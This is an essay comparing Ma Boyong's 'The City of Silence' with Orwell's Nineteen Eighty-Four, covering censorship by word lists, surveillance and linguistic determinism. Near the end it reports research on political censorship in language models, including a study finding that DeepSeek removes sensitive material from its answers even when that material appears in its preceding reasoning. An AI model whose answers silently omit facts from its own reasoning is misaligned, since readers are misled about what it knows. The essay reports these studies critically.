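# Ma Boyong's "The City of Silence" and Orwell's Nineteen Eighty-Four

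## What is "The City of Silence", and which versions of it exist?

"The City of Silence" (寂静之城, *Jijing zhi cheng*) is a science fiction short story by the Chinese novelist Ma Boyong. It appeared in China in 2005 and in Ken Liu's English translation in 2011. It is set in 2046 in the Capital of a country known only as the State, which officially claims that no other country has ever existed. Citizens may write and speak only the words on an ever-shorter official List of Healthy Words, and machines monitor for any other words. Ma openly acknowledges his model in the story. The characters gather in a secret club, where one of them recounts George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* to the others from memory.

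Ma (b. 1980) comes from Chifeng in Inner Mongolia. He is a popular novelist and essayist who won the People's Literature Prize in 2010, and most of his readers know him for historical fiction such as *Lychees of Chang'an*. He likes to mix fact and invention. SFE's *Ma Boyong*, an entry in the online *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, lists a 2007 novel in which a fleet from China's ancient Shang dynasty conquers the Maya, and a 2012 nonfiction book on the coming of the telegraph, with clear parallels to the rise of the internet. *致敬古籍守护者！马伯庸《楚弓计划》打捞文化抗战往事* (2026), a December report on the Chinese portal 网易 (NetEase), describes a full house in a Shanghai bookshop for his new novel 《楚弓计划》 ("The Chu Bow Project"). In the novel, a collector in wartime Shanghai sends out six couriers with identical suitcases to keep a rare edition of the Confucian classics from the Japanese.

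### Orwell's novel

*Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) follows Winston Smith, a minor official in London, which is part of the superstate of Oceania. A single Party rules there in the name of Big Brother, a leader whose face is on posters everywhere and whom nobody seems to have met. A telescreen on Winston's wall both broadcasts to the room and watches it, and he cannot switch it off. The Thought Police use telescreens, spies and informers to hunt for disloyal thought. Winston's job is to rewrite old newspapers to match what the Party now claims. An acquaintance of his compiles the dictionary of Newspeak, the official language, from which the Party removes words so that one day nobody will be able to think a disloyal thought. Winston starts a diary, then a love affair with a young woman, Julia. They approach O'Brien, a senior official whom they wrongly believe to be in the resistance. The Thought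 Police arrest the lovers, O'Brien tortures Winston until he betrays Julia, and by the end of the book Winston loves Big Brother.

### The plot of "The City of Silence"

Arvardan is a programmer who lives alone and rarely goes out. Online he uses a web access code, ARVARDAN19842015BNKF, a permanent identifier tied to his real name, and a browser that opens only approved sites. People whisper that beyond the State's borders "there were other web sites, but those were only urban legends", a line that opens The A.V. Club's review, *The invaluable Invisible Planets introduces the world of Chinese sci-fi*. Arvardan misses the free-flowing online discussions of years ago, so he applies for a permit to use the discussion boards, which the authorities open to very few people.

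He has to leave his rooms to finish the application. Outdoors he must wear a Listener, a device on the ear that sounds a warning at any forbidden word. People pause between words so that the Listeners can recognize each one.

Once his permit comes through and he has access, Arvardan comes across a series of hidden clues, works them out, and follows them to the Talking Club. Its four members call themselves Artemis, Lancelot, Wagner and Duras. Once a week they sit behind curtains that block the Listeners' signals and say whatever they like. Duras read Orwell's novel long ago and tells it to the others in instalments. Arvardan falls for Artemis. He also learns that people elsewhere resist the State, though they are far away and achieve little.

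Meanwhile the authorities keep removing words and introduce the Active Listener, an antenna-like machine that picks up speech through walls. They raid the club on a day when Arvardan is not there. He is left with nobody to talk to and a shrinking list of words, and the story ends with his last walk through the Capital.

### From Chinese magazine to English anthology

Ma published the story in the May 2005 issue of *Science Fiction World* (科幻世界), China's leading science fiction magazine. *A to Z Reviews*, a column in the online fantasy magazine *Black Gate*, puts the Chinese magazine's circulation at more than 130,000, so the story was openly and widely available. It won a Galaxy Award, the best-known prize in Chinese science fiction, which *Science Fiction World* runs.

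Ken Liu's English translation of "The City of Silence" appeared six years after the original. On his website, Liu lists it under November and December 2011, on the World SF Blog. Liu, an American novelist who later became famous for translating Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem*, had only just begun to publish translations then. Only two translations on Ken Liu's list are older, and one of those is also of a story by Ma, "Mark Twain Robots". The editor Lavie Tidhar later included "The City of Silence" in *The Apex Book of World SF 3*, which came out in 2014 according to the list of editions in Author Wars' *The City of Silence*.

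Most people now read the version in *Invisible Planets*, an anthology that Liu edited and translated. Tor published it in the United States in November 2016, and Head of Zeus published a British edition. It contains thirteen stories by seven authors and three essays on the history of the genre in China. All but one of the stories had won awards in China, according to Deighton's review "Invisible Planets" (2018), which first ran in the British magazine *Interzone*. The A.V. Club called the anthology the handiest primer on modern Chinese science fiction to date. This helps explain why so many foreign reviewers read an eleven-year-old magazine story at the same time.

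The English text differs from the Chinese version published in *Science Fiction World*, in which the city of the title was New York. Ma had altered the story himself to get it past the censors, and the American setting gave everyone involved some protection. That protection was limited because, as SFE points out, this New York has dust storms, which are common in Beijing but practically unknown in Manhattan.

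The English version changes New York to the Capital of the State. Black Gate's reviewer first credits Liu with this change, but later supposes that author and translator "apparently" made the changes together. The second account is much more likely, because the English text is closer to what Ma originally intended than the printed Chinese text is, and a translator working only from the magazine could hardly have known what Ma had held back. The English story is best understood as joint work, in which Ma and Liu restored what the censors would have refused and then revised further.

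The change of city is well attested, but otherwise the English version is poor evidence for what Chinese readers saw in 2005, because the story was revised as well as translated. This applies to the scenes in which Duras tells Orwell's novel and to the last scene. Only the English version can safely be compared with *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Ma approved it, and it is probably closer to the story he wanted to write.

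### Is it a satire of China?

A good deal of evidence suggests that the story is about China. A writer who has to disguise a story about forbidden words before a Chinese magazine can print it presumably expects the censors to recognise something in it. The dust storms seem to be a hint to readers in Beijing. The story calls a forbidden word a "sensitive word", which is also what Chinese internet users call a word that a filter blocks. In SFE's view, Ma's books about the past and about alternative pasts also contain covert political commentary that would be risky to make openly. Some teachers take the connection for granted. In *Science Fiction in Literature*, a lesson plan for American high schools, Rodriguez has pupils write about how changes in Chinese politics have shaped Ma's point of view.

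Black Gate's reviewer also argues that moving the story out of New York shifts its criticism from the West to China. That seems to put too much weight on the move. The New York of the 2005 version already partly resembled Beijing. The new setting, the Capital of the State, removes the pretence that the story is about America, but nothing places it in China, and the State denies that any other country exists. English readers who know that the author is Chinese will infer the Chinese setting themselves.

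Liu, the translator, warns against that habit in *Introduction*, the essay that opens *Invisible Planets*. "The City of Silence" is his first example of a story that Western readers will be tempted to take for a "straightforward attack on China's censorship apparatus". He argues that readers abroad bring their own hopes about Chinese politics to Chinese fiction, and that they rely too easily on "subversion" in the sense that pleases the West. He calls it "at best arrogant and at worst dangerous" to assume that Chinese writers have the political concerns that a Western reader would like them to have. In his view they are writing about all of humanity, and about love, technology, language and many other things besides the government.

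Liu's plea rules out less than people who quote it tend to think. He objects to the word "straightforward", and to readings that would reduce two other stories in the book to a single Chinese policy. In the same essay he says Ma uses "overt, wry political metaphors", and he grants that writers in China have long used metaphor to voice dissent. So he leaves room for reading the story as partly about Chinese censorship. The plea is also useful to an author who lives by publishing in China, though Liu doesn't give that as a reason for it.

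SFE goes further than Liu, arguing that it would be "orientalist and overly hopeful" to describe much of Ma's satire as aimed at the People's Republic in particular. It cites the story's prying moderators, browsers that reach only approved sites, and discussion boards that vet people's opinions before letting them in, all of which could appear in a dystopia about any developed country. The hero's search for human company and old-fashioned conversation recalls Ray Bradbury, who wrote *Fahrenheit 451*, and Yevgeny Zamyatin, whose novel *We* came before Orwell's. The argument is persuasive about the technology, which a government anywhere could buy. It is less persuasive about the dust storms, which SFE itself reads as a sign that New York is Beijing in disguise.

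Deighton reaches a similar view. He allows that the story may reflect Chinese experience, but argues that its open reference to *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and its tacit one to *Fahrenheit 451* imply a wider relevance. This inference is a bit hasty. Orwell put a regime with many Soviet features in London, and hardly anyone concludes that his book has nothing to do with the Soviet Union. A writer can use a borrowed model to make a local complaint, and for one who has to deal with censors, a famous foreign model may even be the safest choice.

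Hu's *Book Review* (2017), written for *That's*, an English-language magazine published in China, doesn't mention Chinese censorship. Hu takes the story as a homage to Orwell and calls it "a pale imitation". Hu finds it impossible to believe that almost everyone would quietly go along as the authorities take away word after word and offer no outlet for the feelings that build up.

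## How does language shrink in the story, and how does that differ from Newspeak?

At a meeting of the Talking Club, Wagner, a State web regulator who has read the archives, explains how the List of Healthy Words came about. In his account, people fought over every word and were often winning, which Hu overlooks in objecting that people would never give up their words so quietly. Wagner says the authorities kept cutting the language because people kept finding new uses for it. Orwell's Party, by contrast, planned its cuts in advance.

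### Newspeak

Orwell explains Newspeak in a conversation and an appendix. In the canteen, Winston's acquaintance Syme, who is working on the Eleventh Edition of the dictionary, says with delight that he and his colleagues destroy dozens or even hundreds of words every day, though people suppose they invent them. The appendix, "The Principles of Newspeak", describes the grammar and vocabulary in the dry style of a textbook.

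Newspeak eliminates many words by using regular prefixes. "Ungood" replaces "bad", while "plusgood" and "doubleplusgood" replace "excellent", "splendid" and similar words. The same prefixes can be added to any word, so "uncold" means warm and "doublepluscold" means extremely cold. One root also serves as both noun and verb, so "think" replaces the noun "thought". Endings turn "speed" into "speedful" (rapid) and "speedwise" (quickly).

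The appendix divides the words into three vocabularies. The A vocabulary covers everyday activities like eating, working, getting dressed and climbing the stairs. Most of its words are old ones, such as "dog", "tree" and "sugar", but the Party has reduced each to a single plain meaning. "Free" can still describe a dog free from lice or a field free from weeds, but it can no longer refer to political or intellectual freedom.

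The B vocabulary consists of political compounds. "Goodthink" means orthodoxy, and a "joycamp" is a forced-labour camp. A single compound can replace many older words, as "crimethink" replaces all those related to liberty and equality. The C vocabulary contains technical terms. Specialists learn the list for their own field and few words from other fields' lists, and Newspeak has no general word for science.

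Syme says the purpose of Newspeak is "to narrow the range of thought". According to the appendix, a heretic could still say that Big Brother is ungood, but would have no words to argue the point. Syme expects that by 2050 at the latest, nobody alive will be able to follow the conversation he and Winston are having. The appendix gives the same year for the final switch to Newspeak. The date is so late mainly because translating Shakespeare, Milton, Dickens and others takes time. Ma sets his story in 2046, four years before that deadline. It is a fair guess that he chose the year for that reason, since his hero's web access code contains 1984.

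### Wagner's history of shielding

When Arvardan answers an e-mail, he opens the List as a text file in a second window, picks out words and set phrases, and separates them with slashes. Computers in 2046 can read ordinary sentences, and the authorities only recommend the slashes, but people use them to show the right attitude. If he types a word that is not on the List, the software replaces it with a request to use healthy language. This is called "shielding", a word that is itself shielded. Words for being tired or angry are dangerous too, so an e-mail of complaint would reach its reader as little more than a string of those requests. When the authorities decided that the word for movement was sensitive, Arvardan had to use a clumsier expression for changing place. He even uses the List as a calendar, since it loses a word each day and the seventh removal marks a week.

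According to Wagner, the State began with a much milder system. It shielded particular words, and web site administrators worked from a confidential list of them. Users got round this by misspelling the words or mixing in symbols and digits. Wagner's example is "politics", which appears as "polit/ka" and "politik$" in *Láthatatlan bolygók* (Liu, 2018), the Hungarian edition of the anthology.

The authorities then tried to ban every variant. An invented example, not from the story, shows the scale of the task. If each of the eight letters of "politics" can either stay as it is or be replaced by any of three symbols, the word has 4^8 = 65,536 possible spellings, and the censors have to ban the 65,535 altered ones. If users can also put a slash in any of the seven gaps between the letters, the total rises to more than eight million.

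Nobody has to type out a list of all 65,535 spellings, because one rule that converts each symbol to the letter it stands for catches them all. But the rule covers only the symbols that somebody has already thought of, and a user can think of another in a few seconds.

So the authorities allowed only words from the dictionary. Violations fell sharply for a while, but then people turned to puns, synonyms and rhyming slang, and later to metaphor, metonymy and analogy, all in correctly spelled, innocent words. Whenever the machines began blocking one disguise, people came up with many others.

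The authorities were losing when somebody advised them to stop listing what people must not say and instead specify what they may say, and how. Nobody knows who gave the advice. Some say it was a chief administrator, others a dangerous man whom the police had arrested for using too many sensitive words. The authorities took the advice and replaced the list of sensitive words with the List of Healthy Words.

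The change was smaller than Wagner makes it sound. A rule that allows only dictionary words already amounts to a list of permitted words, though a very long one. But the authorities now controlled the list and could shorten it. They also no longer had to add to a list of banned words each time someone found a new trick, because anything they had failed to foresee was forbidden from the start.

People kept finding ways around the List by combining permitted words and giving the combinations illegal meanings. "Stabilize" written twice came to mean "overthrow," and "stabilize" next to "prosperity" meant "shield." The authorities could stop such codes only by removing the words used in them, so they began deleting words from the List every day.

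Another invented example shows how little each deletion achieves. A list of 1,000 permitted words allows 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 ordered two-word codes. If the authorities delete one word, 998,001 codes remain. If they delete half the list, 250,000 remain, far more than anyone needs, and people can switch to three-word codes. Meanwhile, everyone has lost 500 ordinary words, including people who never sent a coded message.

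Wagner concludes that people could exchange ideas freely even if only two words or two letters were left in the world, and he reminds the others of Morse code. Two words arranged in strings of five give 2^5 = 32 combinations, enough to encode the 26 letters of the English alphabet. One word would also work if people agreed to count how many times the sender repeats it.

But Wagner ignores how much harder it becomes to communicate. A word chosen from a thousand carries about ten times as much information as a word chosen from two, so messages have to get longer as the List gets shorter. Sender and receiver must also agree on the code beforehand, and they have fewer and fewer safe ways to do that. Most people will eventually find that what they wanted to say isn't worth the trouble.

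Lancelot, another member of the club, sees more clearly that the war is causing the language to decline. He says it is getting poorer, drier and more hackneyed, and that more and more people choose silence, which suits the authorities very well. When people use words as code, everyone loses those words, and Lancelot finds it ironic that people's own desire for freedom is driving the language to extinction.

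The rest of the story proves him right. After the raid on the club, the authorities remove "conversation" and "opera", presumably because the members talked about opera and Wagner sang arias. They also shield the number 1984, so Arvardan wakes up to a new access code and programmers have to make sure the number never turns up in their work. Words disappear by the hour, then by the minute. E-mails and forum posts become so uniform that even the hidden codes grow rare, and on the day of Arvardan's last walk the List is empty.

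### A plan and a reaction

Black Gate describes the conflict as one that makes the State both more reactive and more repressive. Its reactiveness is the important difference from Newspeak. Syme can already say which words will be gone by 2050, but Wagner's colleagues can't say which words they will delete tomorrow, because that depends on how people use the present ones tonight. Tor/Forge Blog's *Discussion Questions*, a study guide to the anthology from its American publisher, asks readers whether the two regimes differ in philosophy as well as in technology. They do differ in their philosophy of language. The Party has designed a language to fit its theory of the mind, while the appropriate authorities have no theory and block the messages they fear one after another.

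The Party also adds words to the language. It coins "joycamp" and "goodthink" so that people will absorb the right attitude along with the word, and it wants them to speak fluently, even without thinking. In "The City of Silence", the appropriate authorities have slogans about a healthy web, but they coin almost no words and mostly remove existing ones.

This is why the two processes end differently. The Eleventh Edition of the Newspeak dictionary is meant to be definitive, a small language in which people can still cook, repair machines and praise Big Brother. The List has no such stopping point, because people can make a code out of even one remaining word. A censor who insists on stopping every code therefore has to remove every word.

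The empty List works better as the logical end of a series than as a forecast, because it is hard to believe literally. Arvardan's superiors have to tell him what to program, and a doctor has to ask where it hurts. Orwell saw this difficulty and gave the Party its A and C vocabularies, since it needs workers and engineers. In Ma's story, officials may keep a longer list for themselves, as Wagner mentions that his job allows him a few more words than other people.

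### Words that come back

Some bans in the story are only temporary. One winter the heating in Arvardan's building fails, and the authorities declare the words for warmth, boilers and similar things sensitive, so he can't write to the heating company. When the heating comes back after four days, the words return to the List, and people fill the forums with messages congratulating the authorities on such a prompt repair. By then Arvardan is seriously ill. In his experience, the words for cigarettes and alcohol also disappear when supplies run short and come back when trade recovers.

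The ban stops people from complaining about the cold, but it cannot stop them from thinking about warmth. A man lying in a frozen room knows that he is cold, and Arvardan knows that his neighbours are cold too. But the company receives no letters, the forums contain no record of the failure, and the words are allowed again in time for people to give thanks.

Orwell has a similar episode in the same chapter as Syme's speech. The telescreen reports that crowds have been thanking Big Brother for raising the chocolate ration to twenty grammes a week. Winston remembers that only the day before, the authorities had announced a cut to twenty grammes. The Party needs people to forget what they heard yesterday, and Winston is amazed that they do. Ma's authorities demand much less, because people may remember the cold as long as they had no way of mentioning it at the time.

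### Does a missing word prevent a thought?

Syme's plan rests on the idea that people can't think what they have no words for. Linguists call this linguistic determinism, and few of them accept it in such a strong form. Steven Pinker (1994) discusses Newspeak in *The Language Instinct*, arguing that people think in a mental medium richer than any spoken language and would still have ideas of freedom and equality without names for them. Since there are many more concepts than words, he expects old words would soon take on new senses. He also thinks children would turn Newspeak into a full natural language, possibly within one generation.

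Evidence from medicine also counts against Syme. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews work on people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their ability to speak and understand language. Many can still do sums, reason about causes and work out what other people believe.

Language does have smaller effects on the mind. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue. *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination* (Winawer et al., 2007) found that Russian speakers could tell two blues apart faster when the shades had different names in Russian. English speakers did not show this advantage.

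A more telling case for Ma's story is that of the Pirahã, a people of the Brazilian Amazon whose language has no words for exact numbers. In *Number as a cognitive technology*, Frank, Everett, Fedorenko and colleagues (2008) showed them a row of objects and asked them to lay out the same number of other objects. They did this almost perfectly while they could see the row, even with larger numbers, but their answers became approximate when the researchers hid the row first. The Pirahã could evidently grasp an exact quantity, but without number words they had trouble remembering it.

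These findings weaken Orwell's premise far more than Ma's. Much like the aphasia patients, Arvardan is an adult who learned the words before he lost them. Ma continues the story until the List is empty, and Arvardan can still remember an address and consider a journey. The narrator remarks that technology cannot yet shield thoughts. Winston doesn't disprove Syme's theory, because he grew up speaking ordinary English and nobody in the novel has known only Newspeak. Wagner reports more or less what Pinker predicts, that old words will take on new senses, although Pinker doesn't consider a censor who removes each word as soon as that happens.

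Even if the objection holds, shrinking the language still damages everything that takes more than one person. People can't complain, make plans together or pass on what they know. Arvardan never learns how Orwell's novel ends, because the only person he knew who remembered it has vanished.

Lancelot, a member of the club, believes that people under this pressure eventually go mad because they can no longer think or express themselves. Wagner, another member, adds that the authorities want only fools to be left, since a society of fools is stable. Their view comes close to Syme's theory that removing words makes some thoughts impossible. Linguistic evidence gives that theory little support, though years of isolation may well damage people's minds in ways that missing words cannot.

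Children are the harder case. Lancelot would like to bring his three-year-old son and four-year-old daughter to the club so that they can hear proper conversation while they are learning to talk. Pinker's optimism rests on children making a language among themselves, as deaf children in Nicaragua did when new schools brought them together from the late 1970s. Those children spent all day together, but the State in Ma's story discourages people from going out and meeting, because "what happened after that was difficult to control". In *Ma Boyong's "The City of Silence" and Pandemic Life at Boston University*, McMahon compares this line with the lockdowns of 2020. Children who grew up alone in front of an empty List might have nobody to invent a language with, which makes Ma's version more frightening than Orwell's and harder to refute.

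### Coded speech in China

Many of the evasions in the story come from real life, according to Tor/Forge Blog. The best-known Chinese examples are puns, because so many characters share a sound. When President Hu Jintao made the "harmonious society" his slogan, users joked that censors "harmonised" the posts they deleted. Once filters began to catch that word, people wrote "river crab", which sounds almost the same. In *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions*, Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert (2015) used a program to replace censored keywords with varying characters of the same sound, and posted the results on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. The disguised posts stayed up three times as long as their previously censored counterparts, and most of the native speakers they asked understood 99% of them. The researchers estimated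 that each keyword would add 15 hours of human work a day for Weibo's censors, because the substitutes also occur in harmless posts. If the censors banned the substitutes outright, they would be doing what the State does in the story.

Chinese officials have also targeted wordplay in general. The reviewer for the online magazine Strange Horizons read "The City of Silence" when China had just banned wordplay for breaching the rules on standard Chinese. In October 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Education began a campaign against irregular language online, including distorted sounds, characters and meanings, newly coined internet jargon, and the overuse of obscure expressions. This roughly matches the stage before the great reversal in Wagner's history, when censors chase variants and puns. No Chinese authority has issued a list of the only words people may use,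 and the platforms would have good reason to resist one because they make their money from people talking.

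## What changes when machines do the listening instead of informers?

A list of permitted words has no effect unless somebody checks what people write and say. In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, screens, police officers, neighbours and even children all monitor people. In "The City of Silence", machines do most of the monitoring, and nobody in the Talking Club betrays the others on purpose.

### Telescreens and neighbours

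The telescreen on Winston's wall picks up any sound louder than a very low whisper, and it can see him as long as he stays in front of it. He can only guess how often the Thought Police look in on a particular screen, and he thinks it conceivable that they watch everybody all the time. Because he never knows whether anyone is watching, he puts on an expression of quiet optimism whenever he turns towards the screen. One morning, during the compulsory exercises, the instructor on the screen shouts his name and number and orders him to bend lower.

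Keeping people unsure whether they are being watched saves the Party a great deal of labour. By the novel's figures, Oceania has about 300 million people, of whom about 45 million belong to the Party. Most of the others, the "proles", have no telescreen at home. If one officer could watch ten screens at once and the officers worked in three shifts a day, watching every Party member around the clock would take 13.5 million officers, more than twice the membership of the ruling Inner Party.

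Informers cover much of what the telescreens miss. In the canteen, Winston's neighbour Parsons boasts that the Spies, the Party's organisation for children, have given his little girl an ear trumpet for listening through keyholes. Winston later meets Parsons in a cell, arrested for saying "Down with Big Brother" in his sleep. His seven-year-old daughter had listened at the keyhole and reported him to the patrols the next day. Parsons tells Winston he is proud of her.

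Mr Charrington, a Thought Police officer disguised as a gentle old man who keeps a junk shop, rents Winston and Julia an upstairs room with a telescreen hidden behind a picture of a church. O'Brien uses an Inner Party privilege to switch off his telescreen in front of the lovers, then pretends to enrol them in the resistance. He later plays Winston a recording of the conversation.

Orwell had already combined technology with informers. Charrington won Winston's trust, and the telescreen hidden behind the picture recorded what Winston said. The telescreen would have been of little use without Charrington, because Winston would never have spoken freely in a room where he could see it.

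### From the keyboard to the street

Arvardan's computer makes that kind of trust unnecessary. He has to recite his web access code even to the computer-generated voice that telephones him. People with poor memories print theirs on the backs of their shirts. The authorities say the system prevents the serious problems caused by anonymity. Arvardan doesn't know what those problems are, because using the web anonymously is technically impossible and he has never met anyone who has done it.

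The authorities also supply the computer, in a sealed case. According to Liu's anthology, it has no hard disk and no slot for a disc or a USB stick, so Arvardan can't keep copies of his own e-mails. Programs run from distant servers, and every keystroke and mouse movement goes straight to the authorities. Winston can still write in a blank book, in an alcove the telescreen can't see.

The browser has no address bar, only a fixed row of bookmarks. The authorities reason that other sites are unnecessary if they carry the same material and unhealthy if they carry anything different. According to legend, the Caliph Omar used much the same argument to condemn the library of Alexandria. For entertainment, Arvardan has Solitaire and Minesweeper, which the authorities consider free of sex and violence.

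Few people in "The City of Silence" go out, because they can do most errands online. McMahon points out that the story calls the time when people left home for daily necessities "the primitive past". Those who do go out wear the Listener, so their speech is still filtered. Conn, in *Sinofuturism and Chinese Science Fiction*, observes that Ma puts message boards and speech under the same censorship as print, which contradicts the old hope that people would be uniquely free online. The web even seems to be the model for offline life, since the authorities want to make the real world as healthy as the web.

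The Listener is rather poor at recognizing speech, so people have to pause for at least half a second between words. At an ordinary speed of 150 words a minute, a ten-word sentence takes four seconds. Nine half-second pauses bring it to eight and a half, which is more than enough to ruin a joke. Early dictation programs also required pauses, but by the late 1990s customers could buy software that handled continuous speech. Ma's State is behind the technology of 2005 in this respect, and its citizens have to compensate by pausing.

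The Listener recognises words but cannot judge other sounds. Alone in his room, Arvardan sighs, which the authorities have not yet shielded, and then tries to whistle, badly. *Sound of Subscendence*, a study of the sounds in Orwell's novel, argues that sound always escapes complete control and keeps resistance possible, for example when somebody breaks into song. A prole woman singing in the yard below his window does move Winston, although a machine composed the song. Arvardan's sighs offer less comfort because nobody hears them.

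In "The City of Silence," the club's curtains block signals from the devices people wear on their ears, but they are useless against the Active Listener, which nobody has to wear. It can eavesdrop like the ear trumpet that Parsons's daughter brings home in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, without needing a child at the door.

### Who betrays the club?

Wagner and Artemis are the friends they appear to be to Ma's hero, though readers who know Orwell will probably suspect them. Both work for the web authorities, and both welcome the lonely newcomer into a secret group, much as O'Brien welcomes Winston.

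The harm comes from Arvardan himself. He is a programmer and writes whatever code his superiors order, and they never tell him what it is for. The power-control software he writes turns out to be for the Active Listener, the device that exposes the club. Rodriguez reads the story as showing how people who despise a system can also be its agents. This is also true of Wagner and Artemis, but they know whom they work for, while Arvardan doesn't know enough to refuse.

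Arvardan's guilt is easy to exaggerate, since he wrote only one component, another programmer could have written it, and the authorities would have built the machine without him. Dividing the work among replaceable people also makes the arrangement so effective. In Nineteen Eighty-Four, Parsons's daughter had to decide to report her father and Charrington had to play his part for months, whereas no one in Arvardan's chain of work has to decide to hurt anybody he knows.

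Winston also works for the regime that destroys him, and he knows what he is doing. He forges newspapers, takes pride in his skill, and enjoys the work more than anything else in his life. In that sense he is guiltier than Arvardan, though his forgeries play no part in his arrest.

The State still relies partly on people. When a man begins shouting at a bus stop, Arvardan's first impulse is to report him, and police officers have to come and deal with the man in person. A game that rewards players for catching speakers of forbidden words resembles the training Parsons's daughter gets in the Spies. The authorities still encourage informing, even if they no longer need it to find the club.

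### Is Wagner right about technology?

Wagner complains, unfairly, that Orwell foresaw the progress of totalitarianism but not of technology. The forbidden treatise that Winston reads, supposedly by the Party's enemy Emmanuel Goldstein, says that private life ended when a single device could both receive and transmit. It adds that Oceania makes technical progress only in war or where the results can serve "the diminution of human liberty". Wagner believes something close to this. But he knows the novel only from Duras's retelling, and anyone telling it from memory might well leave out the treatise.

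Nineteen Eighty-Four contains most of the parts of a Listener. Winston dictates his forgeries into a "speakwrite", which turns speech into text, and Julia looks after machines that write novels. But the Party never connects a speakwrite to a telescreen to search for forbidden words. Wagner is right to the extent that Orwell imagined machines that could record people and write for them, but still had a human judge what people said.

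Wagner argues more broadly that "technology is neutral", but that its progress makes a free world freer and a totalitarian world "ever more repressive". The claim about totalitarian worlds has a good deal of support. *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*, a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* essay by the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, reposted by Diendan, argues that citizens who expect surveillance change their behaviour before anyone has to use force. It reports that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000, and nearly 25 years after 2000, though many things besides computers could explain the difference. The essay also finds that regimes which increase digital repression tend to torture and kill more of their opponents too, so the machines seem to supplement the police at the bus stop rather than replace them.

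*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, comes closer to showing cause and effect. It compares more than 9,000 episodes of unrest in China with almost three million government contracts. Local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest. Where they already had more of it, weather that usually favours protest led to less protest than elsewhere. The companies that won the contracts then developed more new software, including products for private customers. This supports Wagner on repression but casts doubt on the idea that technology is neutral, because the regime's orders influenced what the companies developed. Similarly, in Ma's story, nobody would have written Arvardan's power-control code if the authorities had not wanted an Active Listener.

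The hopeful half of the claim, that technical progress makes free countries freer, has not held up well. *Freedom on the Net 2025*, the annual survey by the American organisation Freedom House, found that internet freedom had declined worldwide for the fifteenth year in a row. It declined in half of the 18 countries the survey rates as free and improved in only two. Free countries have had the same technical progress as everyone else, so progress alone does not make them freer.

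### Human and automated censors in China

Chinese censorship has long relied on people as well as software. For *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (2014), King, Pan and Roberts opened accounts on 100 Chinese social media sites and submitted about 1,200 posts. Software held back 40% for review, and 63% of those never appeared. The keyword filters caught posts that supported the government at least as often as posts that criticised it, and human censors had to correct the mistakes. The researchers also set up their own site and bought censorship software for it. The supplier advised them to employ two or three censors for every 50,000 users.

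Language models can take over some of that sorting. In March 2025 Charles Rollet of TechCrunch described a leaked database in *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine*. It contained 133,000 examples of Chinese text, with instructions for a language model to flag anything sensitive about politics, society or the military. One example was a business owner's complaint about local police who extorted money from entrepreneurs. Another used the old saying that when the tree falls, the monkeys scatter. A keyword filter would let that saying through because none of its words is suspicious. The leak shows that somebody was preparing a system to censor text by its meaning, but not who built it or how well it worked.

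Such a censor would make much of the equipment in Ma's story unnecessary. People could speak at normal speed and use any word, and the machine would stop only the remarks that the authorities objected to. Daily life would be far more pleasant than Arvardan's, but dissent would probably be harder. The State in the story restricts everyone's conversation partly because its machines are too crude to distinguish dissent from harmless talk.

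Researchers have studied more closely how language models censor their own answers. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. Some of the models are now old, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

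Refusals are the easiest kind of censorship to notice. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures, in the six official languages of the United Nations. They counted refusals and error messages as hard censorship, and omitting or playing down important facts as soft censorship. They found some censorship in models from every region, mostly suited to the provider's domestic audience. This also counts slightly against Wagner's picture of a free world growing steadily freer.

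*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) examined soft suppression in DeepSeek by comparing the model's final answers to 646 sensitive prompts with the reasoning text it generated first. Sensitive material often appeared in the reasoning but was removed or softened in the answer. The omissions included references to government accountability and to citizens organising. Arvardan similarly edits himself when he replies to an e-mail, though he knows what he has left out.

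The filter can also be built into the model itself. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Chinese developers meet their legal duty to filter content both during training and in the online service. It cites evidence that the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model persists across languages and passes to smaller models trained on its output. Arvardan's computer depends on a connection to the authorities' servers, but a model like R1 keeps much of its censorship even when a user downloads it and runs it offline.

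### Belief or clean output?

Tor/Forge Blog's question about philosophy applies to surveillance as well as to language. The obvious answer is that Orwell's Party wants people to believe, whereas Ma's State only wants their language to be free of forbidden words. O'Brien tells Winston that obedience is not enough, and that the Party converts its heretics before it kills them. Even the wrong facial expression is an offence in Oceania. In the Capital, someone who uses a forbidden word in an e-mail is politely asked to choose another, and Wagner and Artemis can despise the system while working for it.

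Both works also contain evidence on the other side. The Party doesn't much care what the proles believe, as long as they work and cause no trouble, and Julia gets by for years by shouting slogans she finds ridiculous. In Ma's story, the State plays the national anthem when Arvardan logs on, vets people's opinions before it admits them to the discussion boards, and insists that no other country exists. People put slashes between their words just to look loyal. The narrator's remark that technology cannot yet shield thoughts suggests that the authorities would shield them if they could.

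The tools probably explain part of the difference. A device that compares words with a list can detect only whether they are on it, and officials who depend on such devices will tend to treat clean words as loyalty. The Thought Police have people like O'Brien, who spends years studying one man and can practically tell what he is thinking. That takes an enormous amount of skilled labour, which the State in "The City of Silence" seems unwilling to pay for.

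Research on China suggests another aim. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts collected posts from nearly 1,400 social media services before the censors could remove them, then checked which ones disappeared. Harsh criticism of the government often survived. The censors tended to remove posts about events that might bring people together in the street, whether the posts supported or attacked the government. The leaked instructions of 2025 cover a wider range of subjects, so this pattern may no longer hold as neatly. But it fits Ma's authorities well, who discourage outings because people might meet. They may have worried less about what the club's members thought of the State than about five people meeting every week to talk.

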